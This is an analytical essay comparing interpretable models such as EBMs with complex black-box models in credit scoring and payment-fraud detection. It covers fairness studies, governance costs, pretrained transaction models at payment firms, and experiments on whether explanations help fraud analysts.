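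The two studies are consistent with each other. A group can get more approvals while its members face a wider range of interest rates, and Zhao and Cochran didn't model prices. Even if every group gains, some may gain more than others, a concern that Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) also raise in a Philadelphia Fed working paper.

There is also a theoretical case against simple models. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2019) prove that for every simple prediction function, there is a more complex one that is both more efficient and more equitable. They also show that simplicity creates a reason to discriminate. Suppose a scorecard leaves out savings, and a disadvantaged group has less saved on average. Group membership would then help predict savings among applicants with equal points, so a lender that cares only about profit would have a reason to use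 it against them. If the scorecard included savings, group membership might add no useful information.

The proof shows that a better model exists, but a lender may prefer another complex model that is more profitable and less equitable. Simplifying a model can also remove an unfair input, and *Trade-offs Between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, which uses the same framework, notes that simplification may sometimes increase fairness. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's argument is strongest for models that drop inputs or put many different people in one bin, and weaker for an EBM that keeps every input and fits a detailed curve to each.

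Regulators could also allow complex models and audit them for a particular problem. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, tested this with boosted trees that used over 500 inputs from a credit bureau. In their setup, the regulator sees only a linear summary of the model based on a few inputs, and the lender must choose a model whose summary looks acceptable.

Without any rule, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Restricting the lender to a simple linear model narrowed the gap only to 3.5 points and made the predictions considerably worse. Auditing the complex model through the inputs that best summarized its average behaviour cut the gap to 0.9 points. Using the inputs most closely related to differences between the groups instead cut the gap almost to zero, and the predictions remained good.

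This is strong evidence against requiring a linear model with a handful of inputs, but Blattner and colleagues did not test an EBM. In their theory, requiring simple models is still better when the lender's aims differ greatly from the regulator's, when an audit can't easily detect the difference, or when simple models are almost as accurate as complex ones. Additive models often meet the last condition. An audit also works only if the regulator wants to close the gap, and the CFPB no longer recognises discrimination claims based on effects alone.

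### What does a complex model cost to run?

None of the profit or capital estimates above subtracts the cost of governing a complex model, which the studies described here do not estimate. A lender that adopts such a model needs people who can validate and document it, software that produces reasons for refusals, and evidence that those reasons are accurate. It may also face more disputes from applicants and more questions from supervisors.

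A large bank gives up far more than a small lender by choosing the simpler model, because governance costs grow much more slowly than lending does. As a rough example, suppose a black box earns 15 to 20 basis points more than an EBM but needs €300,000 a year of extra staff and software. The extra earnings cover that cost once the lender has €150 million to €200 million in loans. Zhao and Cochran note that smaller lenders may be nervous about managing machine-learning models of any type.

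Undetected errors could cost a lender more than staff do. On €1 billion of loans, the black box's advantage of 15 to 20 basis points is worth €1.5 million to €2 million a year. If a mistake in the model raised the default rate by 0.4 percentage points and the lender lost 45% of each defaulted loan, it would lose €1.8 million, which would cancel about a year of that advantage. Such a mistake is easier to spot in a scorecard, but nobody has counted how often lenders miss one in either kind of model, so the share of the advantage lost to these errors is unknown.

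The available evidence is indirect. De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso cite a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 75% of UK financial firms were using AI, and 46% of those said they only partly understood the technology. This suggests that errors could go unnoticed, but the survey covers every use of AI and doesn't measure losses. In *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models?*, Alonso Robisco and Carbo propose testing explanation methods on artificial datasets that resemble credit data. Such a test could reveal an unreliable method before a lender depends on it, but not how much money its explanations would have cost.

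Legal settlements don't show how much a model's complexity costs a lender. Earnest paid Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle a dispute over its lending model, but a lender with a simple scorecard could also neglect its tests or send inaccurate notices. To measure the cost of complexity, a researcher would need records of staff hours, complaints and corrected errors from lenders that had used both simple and complex models on similar loans. Lenders keep such records but have little reason to publish them.

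## How much does an interpretable fraud model give up?

On the most widely used public card data, an EBM detects fraud about as well as boosted trees do. But those data leave out much of what makes fraud hard to detect, including each card's history. On live payments, a large model that uses such histories cut fraud losses by about a quarter compared with boosted trees. The firms that report such gains compare new models with their own earlier systems, not with an interpretable model given the same information. The full loss in performance from using an interpretable model is therefore unknown. Much of the benefit is also unknown, and in the more realistic of two experiments, explanations slowed fraud analysts down without improving their decisions.

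### Why one payment is not enough

A loan application summarises years of someone's finances, whereas a payment record contains little more than an amount, a merchant, a time and a device. Much of the evidence of fraud lies in what happened just before the payment. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the payment company Ant International. Someone whose payment was rejected tried another card on the same device and internet address. When that failed too, they changed both the card and the device but kept the address, and this third attempt succeeded two minutes after the first.

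The third payment might look ordinary on its own, but a scorecard could still catch it with an input that counts recent rejections from the same internet address. Firms have long built such counts, known as velocity features, and fed them to boosted trees. But someone has to think of each count in advance, and fraudsters adapt. If they discover that a count covers ten minutes, they can wait an hour. Some fraudsters also make months of routine-looking payments on an account before misusing it.

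Links between accounts cause a similar problem. A new account may have a clean record but share a device with five accounts used for fraud. An additive model can take the number of such accounts as an input, but it can't find suspicious patterns in the network that nobody has defined.

The time limit mainly restricts which inputs a firm can have ready, so it is not much of a problem for simple models. Ant allows 250 milliseconds for a whole decision. Fetching the histories takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and running its large model takes another 47 on average. The information about links has to be calculated beforehand. An EBM only looks up values and adds them, and *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) lists it among the fastest models at prediction time.

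Keeping up with new fraud tactics is harder. Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026), in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*, note that an EBM can't learn from each payment as it arrives, and suggest retraining it regularly on small batches. Ant also retrains its boosted trees periodically, so the need for retraining isn't unique to interpretable models.

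### Rules, a score and an analyst

The model is only one part of the system. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large online merchant handles purchases. A random forest scores each purchase from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves purchases that score below 500 (82.1% of the total) and refuses those that score above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review those in between, along with some that the merchant's rules pick out. They can approve a purchase, refuse it, or pass it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer.

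Nobody reads an explanation before an automatic decision. Analysts see explanations mainly for the 15% or so of purchases with mid-range scores, where the model's predictions are least certain.

Written rules remain useful because staff can add one as soon as they notice a new attack. The payment company Stripe did this against card testing, in which thieves try stolen card numbers to see which still work. Card networks don't label these payments, so Stripe had to develop its own labels before it could train a model. It also introduced dozens of limits on how many requests its systems would process in a short time, and these limits alone blocked nearly 40 million card-testing payments within a year. Ant likewise combines its model's score with rules before deciding. When a rule blocks a payment, the reason is clear even if the scoring model is complex.

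### What the public datasets leave out

Apart from the time and the amount, the inputs in the 2013 card data are the numerical mixtures described earlier, labelled V1 to V28. Fazel and colleagues' EBM gave one payment a fraud probability of 92.7%, mainly because V14 was −3.46. That explanation describes the model exactly, but an investigator can't ask a cardholder about V14. The data also contain no card numbers, so researchers can't connect a payment with earlier ones on the same card.

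Other public datasets differ so much that results may not carry over. *Evaluation of explainable artificial intelligence techniques* (de Lima and Pisani, 2026) used the 2013 data and two other card datasets. One, from a 2019 competition, has 433 inputs and a fraud rate of 3.5%, about fifty times the recent European rate for remote payments. The other contains 24 million artificial payments, of which 0.12% are fraudulent. De Lima and Pisani found that SHAP gave better results than LIME but took longer to run. They also counted random forests as interpretable, although 200 trees are too many for a person to trace a payment through.

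The Bank Account Fraud datasets, which *Turning the Tables* introduced, are more useful for studying explanations. Their inputs have ordinary meanings, such as how long the applicant has lived at an address, so an investigator could act on a model's reasons for flagging an application. There are six sets, each with a million artificial applications to open an account, modelled on a real bank's records. Researchers usually judge models on them by recall at a false positive rate of 5%. But an account application resembles a loan application more than a card payment, and researchers can't use these data to measure how much a model gains from following a card over time.

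### Four models with the same limit on false alarms

*Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate* tested logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees on the 2013 data. With the false positive rate limited to 1%, recall ranged from about 0.79 to 0.829, and the random forest had the highest. XGBoost had the highest AUPRC, and logistic regression had the highest precision. For each model, about 39 or 40 of the 100 payments it ranked as most suspicious were frauds.

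The study used 1,000 bootstrap samples to calculate 95% intervals. If the test set held 98 frauds, as in the earlier example, the model with the best recall would catch only four more frauds than the model with the worst, and the interval for a single model's recall would extend about eight percentage points either way.

The models' FPRs also differed somewhat because the researchers chose each threshold on one part of the data and applied it to another. Logistic regression's precision of 0.19 implies that it flagged about 0.6% of genuine payments, well under the limit. The random forest's extra recall may therefore come partly from raising more false alarms.

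This test gives no good reason to prefer a black box. But in Imani and colleagues' comparison on the same data, logistic regression's AUPRC was 0.11 lower than a random forest's, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. A better test of interpretable models is whether an EBM can match the random forest.

### Is an AUC of 0.983 better than 0.975?

Fazel and colleagues tuned an EBM on the 2013 data and reached an AUC of 0.983, which they present as an improvement on an earlier EBM's 0.975. They then trained four other models on the 18 inputs that worked best for the EBM.

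| Model | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.983 | 0.917 | 0.763 | 0.831 |
| Logistic regression | 0.979 | 0.765 | 0.806 | 0.780 |
| XGBoost | 0.977 | 0.806 | 0.822 | 0.814 |
| Random forest | 0.976 | 0.942 | 0.761 | 0.837 |
| Decision tree | 0.924 | 0.699 | 0.810 | 0.746 |

Tuning probably explains little of the improvement in AUC from 0.975 to 0.983. Nori and colleagues got 0.975 using default settings chosen for speed. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* later reported 0.983 for an EBM with the software's default settings. Tuning that model then added 0.0003 to the AUC, but reduced the number of frauds caught from 97 to 93 out of 123.

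The EBM's lead over the other models is also doubtful. Cross-validation let Fazel and colleagues test on all 492 frauds, but the standard error of an AUC of 0.983 is still about 0.004, giving a 95% range of 0.975 to 0.991. For two models tested on the same payments, with the correlation of 0.8 assumed earlier, a lead of more than about 0.005 would be convincing. The EBM led logistic regression by 0.004. It led XGBoost by 0.006 on inputs chosen to suit the EBM, but by 0.004 before that selection.

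The differences in recall are larger, but they mostly reflect how readily each model flags fraud. XGBoost caught about 29 more frauds than the EBM and raised about 63 more false alarms. At the earlier costs of €5 per alert and €76 per fraud, the extra frauds caught would justify the extra alerts. However, the researchers weighted each fraud ten times when training XGBoost and logistic regression, but not the EBM, and this weighting raises the fraud scores a model assigns. Lowering the EBM's threshold might have produced a similar result.

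On these data, using an EBM causes no measurable loss in performance. The data may be too easy to show a difference, because even an EBM with only three inputs had an AUC of 0.975.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* did get better results by starting the EBM from another model's fraud scores. A neural network summarised the inputs, a logistic regression turned the summaries into scores, and the EBM learned to correct those scores. With tuning, this version caught 105 of the 123 frauds and raised three false alarms. However, the EBM's curves now explain only the corrections, because the starting scores come from a black box.

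### Pretrained models at payment firms

Several large firms now train one model on huge numbers of past payments before adapting it to detect fraud. During pretraining, the model might predict a card's next payment or fill in details the developers have hidden. Pretraining doesn't require fraud labels, so it can help where known frauds are scarce. In one of Ant's businesses, the training data contained only 732 frauds. A pretrained model that used a tenth of the labels ranked 28% of the frauds in the test data among the riskiest 0.5% of payments. Without pretraining, the same model ranked only 10% of them that high, even with all the labels.

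The firms all report on their own systems, and most reveal only relative gains. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes the model used by Revolut, a banking app. Visa's researchers have described two models, in *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) and *TransactionGPT* (2025). Stripe announced its model in 2025 without a technical paper.

| Firm | Source | Compared with | Reported gain |
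|---|---|---|---|
| Ant International | Han and colleagues | Boosted trees in live use | Chargebacks 28% lower as a share of payment value |
| Revolut | Ostroukhov and colleagues | Models built for the task | Fraud recall 33% to 66% higher, precision 0.3% to 17% higher, depending on model size |
| Stripe | Stripe | Its previous models | Detection of card-testing attacks on large businesses 64% higher |
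| Visa | Yeh and colleagues | The system in use | Undisclosed measure of abnormal payments 111% higher |
| Visa | *TransactionGPT* | The model in use | Undisclosed measure of anomalies 22% higher |

Relative gains are hard to interpret without the starting value. A 66% rise in recall could mean going from 6% to 10% or from 50% to 83%, and the difference matters to a bank deciding whether to give up a readable model.

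Ant has the strongest evidence because it randomly assigned live payments to the competing models between June and October 2026. It reports a 37.88% reduction in losses over the whole period, but it didn't act on any model's scores for the first eight weeks. Once it did, the chargeback rate was 28% lower under the new model than under the boosted trees, or 26% lower after adjusting for differences in payment dates.

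The lower figures fit the other results better. In the first eight weeks, the 0.5% of payments that the new model ranked riskiest included 29.8% of frauds, compared with 7.4% for the boosted trees. Blocking those payments would leave 70.2% of frauds instead of 92.6%, or 24% fewer. Han and colleagues give no margin of error, and they stopped collecting outcomes eleven days after the last payments, before many chargebacks would have arrived.

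These live figures also show how little the 2013 data resemble a working system. On the 2013 data, logistic regression finds about four in five frauds while flagging no more than 1% of genuine payments. On Ant's platform, the best of three complex models finds three in ten while flagging no more than 0.5% of genuine payments.

Much of the gain seems to come from using payment histories. When Han and colleagues removed the histories from their model in an offline test, recall among the riskiest 0.5% of payments fell from 10.1% to 1.8%. With only the ordinary inputs, recall was 0.3%, worse than choosing payments at random, so that version was too weak to represent what a good scorecard could do. Yeh and colleagues' results are consistent with this. A version of Visa's model trained only to detect abnormal payments was already 96% better than the existing system, so training it for other tasks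 added fairly little.

An EBM with good velocity features might capture part of this gain, but nobody knows how much because the firms compare black-box models only with each other.

### What can a pretrained model explain?

The published explanations mostly show how a model organises payments in general. Yeh and colleagues plot merchants on a map and find that those in the same country lie close together, as do fast-food and full-service restaurants. Han and colleagues plot 2,880 payment histories and find a region dominated by people evading controls. Such maps help engineers check that a model has learned something sensible, but an analyst can't use them to find out why it flagged a particular payment.

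Ostroukhov and colleagues report strong results from a simple linear model that uses the summary of a customer produced by Revolut's pretrained model. The linear model is easy to read, but its inputs are up to 1,024 unnamed numbers, so a reason based on one of them would be as useless to an analyst as V14.

Removing earlier payments from the history one at a time and measuring how far the score falls would be more helpful. This could show, for example, that two recent rejections had raised the score. It would still be a post-hoc explanation, with the problems of stability and faithfulness described earlier. A firm could also use the result to write a new velocity feature for an interpretable model.

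### Do explanations help fraud analysts?

Researchers at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, tested this with three professional analysts (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021, *How can I choose an explainer?*). They gave the analysts real purchases from the merchant described above, all with scores in the range that requires review. The analysts first saw only the payment details, then the model's score as well, and finally an explanation of the score. Each explanation listed the six most influential of 111 inputs, according to SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, which tracks how the prediction changes at each branch of a tree.

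Half the purchases in this experiment were frauds. Amarasinghe and colleagues, some of whom had worked on it, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and a fraud rate of 15%, the real rate among reviewed purchases. They let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague and measured the money lost through wrong decisions as a share of the most the merchant could have earned. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random inputs and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

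| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 | Money lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
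| With random inputs | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant inputs | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the first experiment, analysts worked faster with the score, but their accuracy fell to chance level. Adding explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. The analysts' accuracy probably also suffered because half the purchases were fraudulent and they approved most of them, which makes more sense when fraud is rarer.

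In the second, the score saved analysts about 28 seconds per case, and their accuracy rose. They also passed on 2.2% of cases instead of 5.9%. Explanations added back 6 to 16 seconds per case without significantly improving accuracy or reducing the money lost. Fake explanations did about as well as real ones.

Accuracy is again a poor guide, because approving every purchase would have been 85% accurate, more than the analysts achieved under any condition. The money measure counts a missed fraud as costing three times the purchase price and a wrongly blocked sale as costing 0.8 times the price. On that measure, neither the score nor the explanations made a clear difference.

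The analysts nevertheless said they were sure of their decision more often with LIME (36% of cases) than with the score alone (24%). De Lima and Pisani cite another study in which explanations increased users' trust. Trust is a weak reason to adopt explanations if they don't improve decisions, and it could do harm when the model is wrong.

Three analysts at one merchant are too few to settle the question. The order of the tests may also have affected the times, because SHAP explanations were tested first and fake ones last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. Both experiments used post-hoc explanations of a random forest, so they don't show whether analysts would do better with the exact reasons from an EBM.

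The results may be poor because explanations of false alarms look much like explanations of real frauds. *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate* found that the top three inputs accounted for about 54% of the total SHAP values for real frauds and 55% for false alarms. This comparison is crude because the inputs themselves could still differ, but it suggests that an analyst can't spot a false alarm by how much of the explanation rests on a few inputs.

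### Who needs the explanation?

A refused borrower wants to know what to change before applying again, while a fraud analyst has about a minute to judge whether the cardholder made a payment. A list of influential inputs helps the analyst only if it points to something they can check. In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts' requests were more about the evidence on the payment than about how the model works. They wanted more context, such as how the highlighted inputs related to past decisions, and a screen that directed them to the relevant details so they wouldn't have to read everything.

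A wrongly blocked customer usually wants the payment to go through, and confirming it by text may be enough, without any explanation of the model. Wrongful blocks can also be expensive for the merchant. Amarasinghe and colleagues assume a 50% chance of losing a blocked sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times the sale. Under those assumptions, the expected loss from blocking a genuine €76 purchase is about €61.

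Explanations matter more to customers whom the system blocks repeatedly. Lenders generally refuse credit applicants for reasons that concern the applicants' own finances, but a fraud model that uses links between accounts can block someone because of what other people did. A student might share an internet address with hundreds of neighbours, one of whom tests stolen cards. The student can't fix that, and confirming one purchase may not prevent the next refusal. If the model has a named input for recent rejections from the same address, an employee looking into the student's complaint can find the cause and make an exception.
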